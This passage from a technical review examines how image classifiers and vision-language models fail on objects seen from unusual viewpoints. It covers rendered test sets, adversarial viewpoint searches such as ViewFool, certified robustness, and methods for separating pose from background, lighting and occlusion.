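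Public models make this risk greater because their quality is uneven. Alcorn and colleagues avoided public collections such as ObjectNet3D, whose models mostly lack good textures, and still rejected about 70 of the models they bought. Abbas and Deny downloaded theirs from Sketchfab, a website for sharing 3D models, and kept 17 of about 30. They also changed the texture of the mountain bike and removed or rescaled parts of the jeep. Careful selection improves the pictures, but the remaining objects may be unusually distinctive. With a single model per category, researchers also can't tell a difficult category from a poor model.

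Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on unusual poses of their 30 objects, which reduced its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same categories, the error rate was still 89.2%. High accuracy on a rendered dataset is therefore of little interest if the developer has trained on the same meshes.

People made almost no errors when choosing between two names for each object in Ollikka and colleagues' rotated pictures, so the renderings contained enough information for that choice. Badly modelled undersides are therefore unlikely to explain most of the networks' errors, although they remain a possible explanation because networks may need more surface detail than people do.

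Comparisons with photographs from other datasets are harder to interpret. Abbas and Deny also tested their networks on about 10,000 CO3D frames from ten categories. Average accuracy on these frames was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a later test set collected in the same way as ImageNet. Four networks did nearly as well on CO3D as on ImageNetV2. The drop on ObjectPose was 29.5 points. But CO3D has hardly any views from below, so its smaller drop may reflect easier views rather than better pictures.

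Michalkiewicz and colleagues found a similar contrast with CLIP. They compared stable viewpoints, near which a model's internal features change little, with *accidental viewpoints*, which hide an object's three-dimensional structure, as when a painting is edge-on to the camera. Top-5 accuracy fell from 68.7% at stable viewpoints to 3.0% at accidental ones on rendered ABO objects, and from 93.8% to 75.5% on CO3D frames. A renderer can place the camera exactly edge-on, while someone holding a phone rarely does, so here too the rendered and real images differ in viewpoint as well as medium.

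A stronger check would pair photographs with renderings of the same object in the same unusual pose, including photographs that the classifier gets right. If accuracy were equal on the photographs and the renderings, the reality gap would be too small to matter for those poses.

### Rendered tests and newer models

Ollikka and colleagues also gave their two-choice test to seven vision-language models, the newest of them from 2024. All scored at least 92% on upright objects, but their scores on the 96 rotated pictures varied widely:

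| Model | Accuracy on rotated pictures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

With 96 pictures, a score near 84% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the order of the three models around that level could easily be due to chance. The gap between Gemini and the others is too large to be chance. Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing, perhaps partly because Ollikka and colleagues counted any answer other than the two names as wrong.

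The developers have since replaced all of these models, and more recent studies mostly address other questions. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closest to the ideal rendered test. It changes a 3D object's orientation, material and surroundings, separately and in combination, and adds 130 real photographs to validate the results. But the models have to find the same shape in another picture, which they could do without being able to name it.

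Tests from 2026 show that models can do well at one task and much worse at a related one. Wang and colleagues found that 12 vision-language models were right 87.8% of the time, on average, about whether an object had turned. When the models had to compare the angle with 90°, they scored 37.9%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people scored 93.3%. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested naming and rotation on the same image collection, PACS. The models named the objects almost perfectly but did much worse at recognising rotation. PACS images are flat, so turning them reveals no new side of the object, and near-perfect naming there doesn't imply that a model would recognise a truck from its underside.

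## Searching for the viewpoints at which a model fails

Researchers can use a program to search for camera angles at which a given model fails, instead of choosing the angles in advance. They call the angles it finds *adversarial viewpoints*.

A model can have high average accuracy and still fail completely at some angles, which may be the ones that matter most in a particular use. A camera mounted over a conveyor belt sees every object from above, so a model that fails at that angle would fail constantly there. Random testing can also miss rare failures. If a model fails at 1% of viewpoints, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 random views of an object will include none of them. Trying every combination of ten values for each of the six pose numbers would take a million pictures per object. Random poses were enough for Alcorn and colleagues because Inception-v3 failed at nearly all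 of them, but testing a stronger model calls for a search that uses each result to choose the next viewpoint.

### How ViewFool searches

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, describe a search that needs about 100 images of an object rather than a 3D model:

1. The researcher photographs the object from many sides, and COLMAP recovers the camera positions.
2. A neural network learns the object's appearance as a *neural radiance field* (NeRF), which can produce views that nobody photographed.
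3. The program sets up a probability distribution over six camera parameters.
4. It draws 50 viewpoints from the distribution, renders them, measures how badly the classifier does on each, and shifts the distribution towards the worst ones. It repeats this step 100 times.

For any point in space and viewing direction, the network in step 2 outputs a colour c and a density τ. The renderer adds up points along the line of sight to get the colour of a pixel:

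```
C = Σ T_i · (1 − exp(−τ_i δ_i)) · c_i,   where T_i = exp(−Σ_{j<i} τ_j δ_j)
```

Here δ_i is the distance from one point to the next, and T_i is the share of light that gets past the points nearer to the camera, so a dense surface hides whatever is behind it. Training adjusts the network until the rendered pixels match the photographs.

Three of the camera parameters are angles: ψ is the camera's position around the object and covers the full circle, θ is the rotation of the image in its own plane, up to 30° either way, and φ is the camera's elevation, from 20° to 160°. A φ of 90° seems to be a level view, so the camera would range from 70° above level to 70° below it. The other three parameters shift the camera by up to 0.5 or 1 unit from a starting point 4 units from the object. Dong and colleagues chose these limits to keep the objects recognisable to people, but they don't report testing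 this with human viewers.

The search looks for the distribution p that maximises

```
E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p),   where H(p) = −E[ log p(v) ]
```

- E is the average over viewpoints v drawn from p.
- R(v) is the picture rendered from viewpoint v, f is the classifier, and y is the correct label.
- L is the classification loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
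- H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the viewpoints become more varied.
- λ sets how much variety counts relative to loss. Dong and colleagues used 0.01.

Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its weight on the single worst viewpoint, because an average can't exceed its largest value. A photographer could hardly match that viewpoint exactly, and the classifier might fail there only because of a small flaw in the rendering.

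To keep every viewpoint within the limits, the program draws a number u for each camera parameter from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, then sets the parameter to v = a · tanh(u) + b. Here tanh(u) always lies between −1 and 1, a is half the width of the permitted range, and b is its midpoint. The search adjusts only μ and σ for each parameter.

Calculus could in principle give the best adjustment directly, but for one 400 × 400 picture this would take more than 300 GB of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues estimate it from the sampled viewpoints instead. If u = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution, the adjustments are proportional to

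```
for μ:  E[ L · σε − 2λ · tanh(μ + σε) ]
for σ:  E[ L · σ(ε² − 1)/2 + λ · (1 − 2σε · tanh(μ + σε)) / σ ]
```

Suppose σ is 1 and the samples at ε = 1 and ε = −1 have losses of 3 and 1. The average of L · σε is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so μ moves towards the first sample. The spread σ grows if viewpoints far from the mean have higher losses than those near it. The λ terms pull μ back from the limits and generally widen σ. The main text of *ViewFool* prints a minus sign before the second λ term, but the derivation in its appendix gives a plus.

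This method needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also works on models whose internals are undisclosed. However, it is slow. On one graphics card, each object took about 6.5 hours for the radiance field and 4.5 hours for the search.

The entropy term worked as intended in a search against ResNet-50. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 increased the spread of ψ from 4.6° to 21.6°, while the share of sampled pictures the model got wrong fell only from 92.0% to 88.8%.

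### Natural, random and searched views

For their main test, Dong and colleagues used 3D models of 100 objects from ImageNet categories, such as a teapot, a sports car and a hammer. They rendered 100 images of each from the upper hemisphere to train the radiance fields. ResNet-50 made the following errors:

| Viewpoints | Source of the pictures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| natural | original 3D models | 19.3% |
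| random, within the permitted range | radiance fields | 54.0% |
| searched, within the same range | radiance fields | 88.8% |

The increase from 19% to 54% reflects both the wider range of viewpoints and the switch from the original models to radiance fields, so unusual angles probably cause only part of it. When Dong and colleagues kept the camera at one fairly ordinary angle and shifted it at random, ResNet-50 still got 38% of the pictures wrong. Some of those errors could come from flaws in the radiance fields or from objects that happened to face away from the camera.

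The increase from 54% to 89% is easier to interpret, because both figures use the same renderer and range of viewpoints. It measures how much worse the model does when the search picks the viewpoints, so the 89% does not estimate how often ResNet-50 fails in general. The 54% is closer to such an estimate, but only for this range of viewpoints.

Many of the failures that the search finds don't require an unfamiliar side of the object. In another experiment, the search could shift the camera and rotate the picture by up to 30°, but it had to view the object from one fixed side. ResNet-50 got 77% of the resulting pictures wrong. It might have misnamed some of these objects from that side even without these changes.

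### ImageNet-V

Running the search for every new classifier would take a lot of computation, so Dong and colleagues also made a fixed test set, ImageNet-V. It contains 100 pictures of each of the 100 objects, with viewpoints sampled from the distributions that the search found for ResNet-50. All backgrounds are white, so scenery cannot mislead the classifier. Because the 10,000 pictures show only 100 objects, they provide much less statistical evidence than pictures of 10,000 different objects would.

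Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers trained on ImageNet. On natural views, 26 of them scored at least 70%, and on ImageNet-V none reached 50%. The exact scores are in Dong and colleagues' code repository, and a selection shows the range:

| Classifier | Natural views (%) | ImageNet-V (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-H | 83.7 | 49.9 |
| Swin-L | 90.0 | 47.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 86.0 | 37.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.2 | 30.4 |
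| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 73.3 | 18.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 38.1 | 8.2 |

The top three models are transformers, and larger models mostly do better than smaller ones of the same design. As on OOD-CV, training with AugMix doesn't help. The natural score matters because a model may do poorly on these renderings in general. The model in the last row recognises only 38% of the objects from ordinary angles, so its 8% on ImageNet-V is weak evidence about the effect of viewpoint.

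ResNet-50 classified only 11% of the searched pictures correctly in the original experiment but 23.6% of those in ImageNet-V, even though both sets come from distributions found in the same way. Dong and colleagues don't discuss this difference. A different set of trained weights could explain it, since the model's accuracy on natural views also differs between the two (80.7% and 78.1%).

### Other models, original objects and photographs

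Choosing pictures because ResNet-50 fails on them could make that model look worse than others. If its failures were unique to it, other models would do no worse on the views found by the search than on random ones.

Dong and colleagues tested nine other classifiers on views searched against ResNet-50, and all of them made errors on 60% to 90% of the pictures. They didn't report how these models do on random views. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, later supplied that baseline for three of them. Combining the two studies gives these error rates, in per cent:

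| Model | Random views (2023) | Views searched against ResNet-50 (2022) | Views searched against the model itself (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64 | 89 | 92 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79 | 83 | 96 |
| DeiT-B | 32 | 69 | 80 |
| Swin-B | 20 | 60 | 74 |

The comparison is rough because differences in setup changed ResNet-50's error on random views from 54% to 64%. But the two transformers, DeiT-B and Swin-B, did far worse on ResNet-50's difficult views than on random ones, so they evidently fail at many of the same viewpoints as ResNet-50. For EfficientNet-B0, the difference between difficult and random views is too small to show this.

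The three other models did worse still, by 11 to 14 points, when the search targeted them directly. ImageNet-V therefore probably underestimates how badly a new model does at its own worst viewpoints, and measuring that requires a new search.

Flaws in the radiance fields are another possible cause of failure. The training images came from the upper hemisphere, but the search could apparently place the camera below the object, where the radiance field has to extrapolate the object's appearance. Dong and colleagues checked this by rendering the original 3D models from the central viewpoint of each searched distribution. ResNet-50 misclassified 98 of the 100 objects in the radiance-field images and 91 in the renderings of the 3D models. Most of the failures at these viewpoints therefore don't depend on the radiance field, although a badly modelled underside could still cause some of them.

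This check covers one viewpoint per object, whereas ImageNet-V has 100. The radiance fields also affected the results more when the search could only shift the camera. In that case, ResNet-50 misclassified 67 objects in the radiance-field pictures and 46 in the original renderings.

The most direct test used real objects. Dong and colleagues took 100 phone photographs of each of eight objects, standing on white paper, and ran the search against ResNet-50. They then filmed each object from around the central viewpoint and classified 100 frames:

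| Object | Frames misclassified |
|---|---|
| Warplane 1 | 100% |
| Warplane 2 | 81% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| French loaf | 99% |
| Orange | 0% |

The search found viewpoints at which the model failed for seven of the eight objects. The exception was an orange, which looks much the same from every side. The test is small and has no comparison with randomly chosen viewpoints, but it shows that the failures occur in real photographs. The search also found failures for four more objects photographed without the white paper, including a street sign and a traffic light outdoors.

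### Finding several weak spots at once

ViewFool's distribution has a single peak, but a model may fail in several separate regions, for example from above and from behind. Ruan and colleagues found several such regions when they plotted ResNet-50's loss against the camera angles. Their search method, GMVFool, replaces the single normal distribution with a mixture of K of them:

```
p(u) = Σ ω_k · N(u; μ_k, σ_k²),   where the weights ω_k add up to 1
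```

The program draws a viewpoint by picking one of the K components, with probability equal to its weight ω_k, and sampling from it. The search adjusts the weights along with the means and spreads. If the model fails on an object in only a few regions of viewpoints, the extra components overlap or their weights shrink towards zero.

ResNet-50 made errors on 91.6% of the pictures sampled with five components, about the same as ViewFool's 91.5%, but the entropy rose from −10.1 to −0.7. Five separate regions as narrow as ViewFool's single one would have raised the entropy by at most ln 5, or about 1.6, so the individual regions must also have become wider.

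GMVFool takes about three minutes per object, compared with eight hours for ViewFool on the same type of graphics card. Much of the speedup probably comes from Instant-NGP, a faster kind of radiance field. At that speed, it takes about five hours to search 100 objects for viewpoints at which a new model fails.

Ruan and colleagues used GMVFool to build ImageNet-V+, which contains 100 views of each of 1,000 3D objects from 100 ImageNet categories. The objects come from IM3D, a collection they made for training and testing. This time they searched for viewpoints at which ViT-B/16 fails. The best of 40 ImageNet-trained classifiers, again MAE ViT-H, scored 29.4%.

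The choice of target model may have affected the ranking. ViT-B/16 scored 11.8% on ImageNet-V+, below ResNet-50's 15.7%, although it had done better than ResNet-50 in the *ViewFool* experiments when each model was itself the target. But ViT-B/16 also scored slightly lower than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V, where the search targeted ResNet-50, so the choice of target can't fully explain the ranking. Using several target models, or leaving the target out of the ranking, would reduce the problem.

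Vision-language models lost accuracy too. Ruan and colleagues report that the largest BLIP-2 model they tested scored 77.4% on ImageNet photographs and 57.9% on ImageNet-V+, a drop of 19.5 points. These two datasets differ in viewpoint, but also in that one contains photographs and the other renderings. On ordinary renderings of the IM3D objects, the same model scored 83.8%, so the drop associated with the views found by the search is closer to 26 points.

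### How far the scores can move

Low scores on these datasets don't mean that the pictures are impossible to recognise. In Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), *Omniview-Tuning*, further training raised the scores of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, considerably. The method adjusts a small part of the model so that its internal features for different views of one object become more alike. Zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows:

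| OpenCLIP model | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ | OOD-CV, unusual poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 54.4 → 61.9 | 37.1 → 59.5 | 46.9 → 52.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.1 → 65.4 | 44.2 → 61.7 | 48.5 → 56.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.7 → 72.2 | 53.2 → 69.8 | 52.4 → 57.3 |

The gains on ImageNet-V+ are 17 to 22 points, two to three times those on ImageNet-V. One likely reason is that the training data include IM3D, which supplied the objects in ImageNet-V+. Ruan and colleagues don't mention holding any of these objects back, so the models may have partly learned them. The gains of 5 to 8 points on OOD-CV are better evidence of a general improvement, because OOD-CV uses real photographs of other objects.

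A chart in the published version shows a gain of 24.0 points on ImageNet-V+ for ViT-L/14. That figure matches the difference between OpenAI's original CLIP (45.8%) and the tuned OpenCLIP (69.8%). OpenCLIP itself gained 16.6 points from tuning.

Earlier work shows a similar contrast between datasets. Ruan and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on adversarial viewpoints of 900 IM3D objects, and its score on ImageNet-V+ rose from 11.8% to 75.5%. Most objects in that test were apparently also in the training data, but memorising them can't explain the whole gain, because accuracy on newly searched views of the 100 objects held back from training also rose, from 29% to 83%. On the photographs in ObjectNet, the same kind of training raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 35.9% to 37.4%. A high score on searched renderings is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise objects from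 odd angles in people's homes.

Models also improved without special training for viewpoint. Before tuning, MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, another relative of CLIP, scored 77.3% on ImageNet-V and 66.4% on ImageNet-V+. Tuning raised these scores to 79.3% and 75.4%. Part of MetaCLIP's lead over the 2022 classifiers may come from an easier task, if the zero-shot test used fewer category names than ImageNet's 1,000. These results predate Perception Encoder and DINOv3, so they don't show how the strongest recent models would do.

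### Certified viewpoint robustness

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. *Certified viewpoint robustness* means a guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same for every viewpoint within some distance of a starting view. Ruan and colleagues' method for this, ViewRS, builds a smoothed classifier g by averaging the original classifier's output over random changes in viewpoint:

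```
g(v) = E[ f(R(v + ε)) ],   with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)
```

If the leading label has an average probability p_A above one half, the smoothed answer can't change for any shift shorter than

```
r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)
```

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. Ruan and colleagues set σ to 0.1, apparently measuring each camera parameter in units of half its permitted range. For p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128. If only ψ changes, this allows 0.128 × 180°, or 23°, in either direction around the object.

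The radius limits the combined length of all six changes, so each parameter can change much less when they all change together. Spread equally over the six parameters, a radius of 0.1 allows about 7° in ψ, 1° in θ and 3° in φ, along with small shifts of the camera. Ruan and colleagues illustrate the same radius with changes of 3°, 18° and 7°, which are the limits when only one parameter changes. The first two values are swapped, and should be 18° for ψ and 3° for θ.

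The program can only estimate p_A from samples, so the guarantee is statistical. With 1,000 samples and a permitted failure probability of 0.001, even a perfect result shows only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. The certified radius therefore can't exceed about 0.25, however robust the model is.

With an ordinary view of the IM3D test objects as the starting point, ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 41% and an average radius of 0.105. Swin-B, which also did better in the searches, reached 85% and 0.184. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the network a developer would normally use, and to radiance-field images rather than photographs. It also covers only views near the starting one, so a model certified for a car seen from the front can still fail on the same car seen from below.

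## Ruling out other causes of failure

A model may recognise a kettle from the side but not from above because of the viewpoint, or because the kettle looks smaller, has a worktop behind it instead of a tiled wall, or has its spout out of sight. A program that searches for bad viewpoints keeps any view that raises the error, whatever the reason, so a researcher has to check the other explanations before attributing a failure to the viewpoint.

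### Changing one factor at a time

The most direct check is to change each nuisance factor alone and measure how much accuracy falls. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) applies this check to 2,700 objects, 50 from each of 54 categories, taken from 3D Warehouse, a public library of 3D models. Every object had a standard pose, size, position, lighting colour and background. The researchers varied one factor at a time and kept the other four at their standard values. Pose, size, position and lighting colour each took 101 evenly spaced values, and the backgrounds were 25 photographs of sky, water, cities, homes and grass, which gives 429 pictures per object. A further 5.8 million pictures vary the factors in pairs or all together.

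They tested eleven pretrained models by training either a linear probe or the whole model (fine-tuning) on objects in the standard setting. They then measured accuracy on new objects, first in the standard setting and then with one factor changed. They also tested CLIP zero-shot. Accuracy fell by this many percentage points:

| Factor changed | Linear probe, average of 11 models | Fine-tuned, average of 11 models | CLIP, zero-shot |
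|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 | 14.1 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 | 6.5 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 | 11.7 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Pose caused the largest drop in all eleven models, with both kinds of training. Nothing else changed, so neither scenery nor lighting can explain the drop. Its exact size is less certain, because the classifiers had trained on objects in the standard pose and may have come to rely on it. The zero-shot test avoids this problem, but CLIP recognised only 30.1% of the objects even in the standard setting, and changing the pose reduced that figure by almost half.

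A low starting accuracy can also make a model look robust. A linear probe on MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of images, lost only 13.8 points when the pose changed, by far the smallest drop. But it had scored 21.1% in the standard setting, so it lost about two thirds of its correct answers. The CLIP probe fell 42.4 points from 72.2%, losing about 59% of its correct answers.

The fine-tuned models varied less in their drop for pose, which ranged from 46 to 56 points, than in their drop for background, which ranged from 10 to 45. If the two effects simply added up, a test that changes viewpoint and background together, as ObjectNet does, would rank these models mainly by how well they cope with new backgrounds.

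Comparing factors is harder because they have no common unit. Over the ranges that Ibrahim and colleagues chose, pose may seem to matter twenty times as much as lighting colour, but a stronger change in lighting might have caused more failures.

### The same test in a game engine

Results from the *PUG* datasets show how much the range matters. *PUG* describes a system built on Unreal Engine that works as follows:

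1. The researchers import 3D objects and scenes into the engine and build a general-purpose environment with adjustable settings.
2. They compile it into a program that waits for instructions.
3. A short Python script sends the program a list of settings, such as the scene, the object's rotation and the colour of the light.
4. The program applies the settings, freezes the scene and returns a picture. This takes about one second on a single graphics card.

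PUG: ImageNet, the part of the collection meant for ImageNet classifiers, has 724 objects and changes one factor at a time. Each object appears in 122 pictures: 64 with different backgrounds, 36 with different camera or object angles, 9 with different surface textures, 7 with different lights and 6 with different sizes. The object is on a plain salt flat except when the background or light changes.

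Averaging the published scores of the eleven models gives:

| What changed | Settings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object yaw | 6 angles, including 0° | 44.4% |
| Object pitch | 6 angles from 45° to 270° | 25.9% |
| Object roll | 6 angles from 45° to 270° | 24.3% |
| Size | 6 scales from 0.5 to 1.6 | 41.0% |
| Texture | 9 textures | 32.9% |
| Background | 64 scenes | 29.3% |
| Light | 7 colours | 8.5% |

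These are accuracies rather than drops, so they include everything else that makes the pictures hard, such as the uneven quality of the 3D models. Comparing rows helps, because the same 724 objects appear in each. Pitching or rolling an object is clearly worse than turning it about its vertical axis. The yaw pictures have the advantage of including the standard view at 0°, but this can't explain the difference. Even if the models had recognised every object at 0°, their average over the other five angles would be

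(6 × 44.4 − 100) / 5 ≈ 33%

which is still above the scores for pitch and roll.

Light has the lowest score here, but it had almost no effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' test. The *PUG* lights include pure red, green and blue, which remove most of an object's own colours. The lighting pictures also use an opera house instead of the salt flat, so their score combines the effects of light and scene. The background pictures that show the same opera house under ordinary light would be a fairer baseline.

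A researcher can calculate such baselines because a file lists the settings of every picture. The baseline for the angles is the object at 0° on the salt flat with its original texture. Nobody filtered the pictures for occlusion, so a researcher may also want to check whether the scenery hides any objects.

Tests that vary one factor at a time can't show whether a bad viewpoint does more harm in some scenes than in others. PUG: Animals can, because it contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, 215,040 pictures in all. If a model recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, with the other settings unchanged, the change of scene must have caused the failure. However, the number of pictures needed grows quickly with each added factor, and PUG: Animals covers only four azimuths and none of the overturned poses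 that cause the most failures.

### Testing the background separately

Changing the background behind an upright object shows whether a model depends on scenery, but the effect may differ when the object is hard to recognise. Abbas and Deny tested both cases with their ObjectPose renderings.

The natural backgrounds behind the objects in unusual poses contained nothing from ImageNet's categories. Replacing them with plain grey lowered the accuracy of most of the 38 networks but raised that of the best ones.

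One test kept the object fixed upright and rotated the background photograph through a full circle in 2° steps. The object's pixels didn't change, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the background. The weak networks lost some accuracy, while the strong ones were unaffected.

Because scenery helps the weak networks, their scores for unusual poses on natural backgrounds are higher than they would be from the object alone.

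The strong networks' results are harder to explain. Strange scenery didn't affect their accuracy when the object was upright, yet ordinary scenery lowered it when the object was in a strange pose. Perhaps scenery affects these networks only when the object is difficult to recognise, which would fit the OOD-CV finding that unusual pose and unusual context together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Or the upright objects, which Abbas and Deny had selected for being easy to recognise, may have been too easy to reveal a small effect.

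The background also affects comparisons between networks. The weak networks do worse on grey backgrounds than on natural scenes, while the strong ones do better, so the gap between them is larger on grey. A plain background is better for measuring how well a model recognises the object itself. Predicting errors in a warehouse requires pictures of warehouses, although the shelves in the background will probably account for part of the score.

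The safest design uses four images of each object, taken or rendered from an ordinary and an unusual viewpoint against both a plain and a natural background. If accuracy drops by a similar amount between viewpoints on both backgrounds, the background is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Why a common difference may not be a cause

With existing photographs, researchers can't change one factor and keep the rest the same, but they can ask people to describe how each photograph differs from a typical one. They can then check which differences go along with errors. Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) collected such descriptions in *ImageNet-X* for all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which is normally used for testing.

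An annotator compared each photograph with three *prototypes*, the pictures of the same category that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotator marked which of 16 factors, including pose, background, size, texture and occlusion, set the photograph apart, and described the difference in words.

Pose was the most common difference, marked on 39,862 photographs, or 80%. Because the label is so common, finding it on most of a model's errors doesn't show that pose caused them. If a model got 10,000 of the 50,000 photographs wrong and pose had no effect, about 80% of the errors, or 8,000, would still have the pose label.

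The *error ratio* corrects for this by comparing a model's error rate on photographs with a given label with its error rate on all photographs:

```
error ratio = (error rate on photographs with the label) / (error rate on all photographs)
            = (share of errors with the label) / (share of all photographs with the label)
```

The two lines are equal by Bayes' rule. In the example, the second line gives 80% / 80% = 1, so errors are no more common among photographs with the pose label than among the others.

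A ratio near 1 can hide a real effect when a label is very common. If 80% of the photographs have the label, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25, even if every single error has it. Take a model with an overall error rate of 16% and a ratio of 1.1. Its error rate is 17.6% on photographs with the label and

(16 − 0.8 × 17.6) / 0.2 = 9.6%

on the rest, so the error rate is nearly twice as high with the label as without it. Comparing the two groups directly makes this easier to see.

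Idrissi and colleagues reduced the problem by assigning one main factor to each photograph. They used software to select the marked factor that best matched the annotator's written description. Pose was the main factor for 15,031 photographs, or 30%, which raises the highest possible ratio to about 3.3.

With these labels, pose was among the factors least associated with the mistakes of a vision transformer with 84% accuracy. Photographs labelled for texture, occlusion or subcategory (such as an unusual breed of dog) had error rates just over twice the model's overall rate, meaning that it got about a third of them wrong. The pattern was similar across the 209 models in a wider comparison.

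This seems to contradict the 42-point drop that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, but "pose" means different things in the two studies. In ImageNet-X, a dog differs in pose if it faces left instead of right or sits in a corner of the picture. Annotators often described the difference with phrases such as "side-view", "top-view" and "facing-left". ImageNet-X shows that models handle the usual variety of poses well. It provides little evidence about unusual poses, such as upside-down trucks, because photographers rarely take pictures of them.

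Idrissi and colleagues found that models trained on random crops of photographs made fewer errors on the pose group. Cropping moves an object within the picture but can't show a new side of it, so the pose label probably measures position, at least in part.

Choosing one main factor for each photograph may also understate the effect of pose. If a photograph shows a dog from behind and half hidden by a fence, the annotator may well write about the fence, so the photograph counts under occlusion. The photographs left in the pose group would tend to be those without a more serious problem. Pose also varies more in photographs of dogs than in those of clothes and household goods, so some of the difference between groups comes from the categories they contain. Comparing error rates within each category would remove the differences due to category.

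Incorrect labels in the dataset can also distort the ratios. Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with corrected ones and found that the original labels were least accurate for the same factors on which models did worst. A model that correctly names an unusual breed may therefore be marked wrong.

### Views that hide the object's shape

Some pictures don't contain enough information to identify the object correctly. Abbas and Deny give the example of a jeep seen from below, which could be any sort of car. Accidental viewpoints also hide information, but moving the camera slightly reveals it.

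A painting 60 cm wide and 2 cm thick shows how sudden this is. If the camera is far away and the painting is turned by an angle α from edge-on, its apparent width is

60 · sin α + 2 · cos α

The apparent width is 2.0 cm at 0° and 7.2 cm at 5°, so a 5° turn more than triples it. The same turn from the front changes it by only about half a millimetre.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues used this sensitivity to find such views automatically. Their *instability score* measures how much a model's internal features change between a view and its neighbours:

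```
instability(v) = (1 / n) · Σ d( f(v), f(u) )
```

Here f(v) is the list of numbers the model computes for view v, and u runs over the n views within a fixed distance of v. The cosine distance, d, is 0 when two lists point in the same direction. A view with two neighbours at cosine distances of 0.3 and 0.1 has a score of 0.2.

A view counted as unstable if its score was in the top 3% for that model and dataset. The unstable views were then divided into two clusters by their features. The tighter cluster contained mostly accidental views, while the other contained unusual-looking views, such as a cushion seen from an odd side.

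CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the ABO renderings was 40.2% for stable views, 22.5% for unusual ones and 0.8% for accidental ones. Many of ABO's 103 categories overlap, so counting only the model's first answer lowers all three scores. On CO3D's video frames, CLIP scored 78.6%, 68.5% and 48.4% for the same three types of view.

The method has several limits:

- The threshold fixes the share of unstable views in advance. Even an extremely robust model would have 3% of its views above the threshold, so the number of unstable views can't show which model is more robust.
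- ABO's neighbouring views also differ in elevation and lighting, so a change in light could make a view look unstable.
- The groups may contain different objects. A side table had no unstable views at all, while thin objects such as paintings have two edge-on sides. If CLIP has trouble with ABO's paintings even from the front, some of the drop comes from the objects rather than the views. Comparing stable and accidental views of the same objects would settle this.
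- The split between unusual and accidental is rough. On 2,000 views that a person had sorted, half of them accidental, CLIP's clusters matched the person's judgement 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DINO's matched it 88.2% of the time.

The nine models also disagreed about which views were unusual. Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of views that both models in a pair put in a group by the number that at least one of them put there. The average was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unusual ones. It was 0.99 for stable views, but two random selections of 97% of the views would score about 0.94. An "unusual" view is therefore unusual for a particular model. Nobody checked how often such views occurred in the training data.

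A model can fail at an accidental viewpoint even when the picture contains a usable clue to what the object is. A linear probe trained on CLIP's features of other ABO objects scored 63.2% on accidental views, where CLIP's own zero-shot answers were almost always wrong. The probe may only have learned that a thin upright strip in ABO is usually wall art, but that is still a usable clue. The instability score can identify views worth checking, but it can't show that a picture is impossible to recognise.

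### Asking people which pictures are solvable

Showing a picture to people is a more direct test of whether it contains enough information to identify the object. If they recognise the object and the model does not, the information must be there, and the model has failed to use it.

The human results of Ollikka and colleagues depended strongly on viewing time. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150, followed by half a second of coloured noise to interrupt any further processing. Then they chose between two names. They later repeated the test with no time limit, taking two seconds on average:

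| Viewing time | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| unlimited | 98.0% | 98.9% |

When people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, they did about as well on rotated objects as the five vision networks, which averaged 67.1%. People's answers without a time limit show that nearly all the pictures were solvable, so the errors at 40 milliseconds don't mean that many of the pictures were unrecognisable. Short viewing times are useful for comparing how people and networks process pictures, but not for deciding which pictures to keep in a test.

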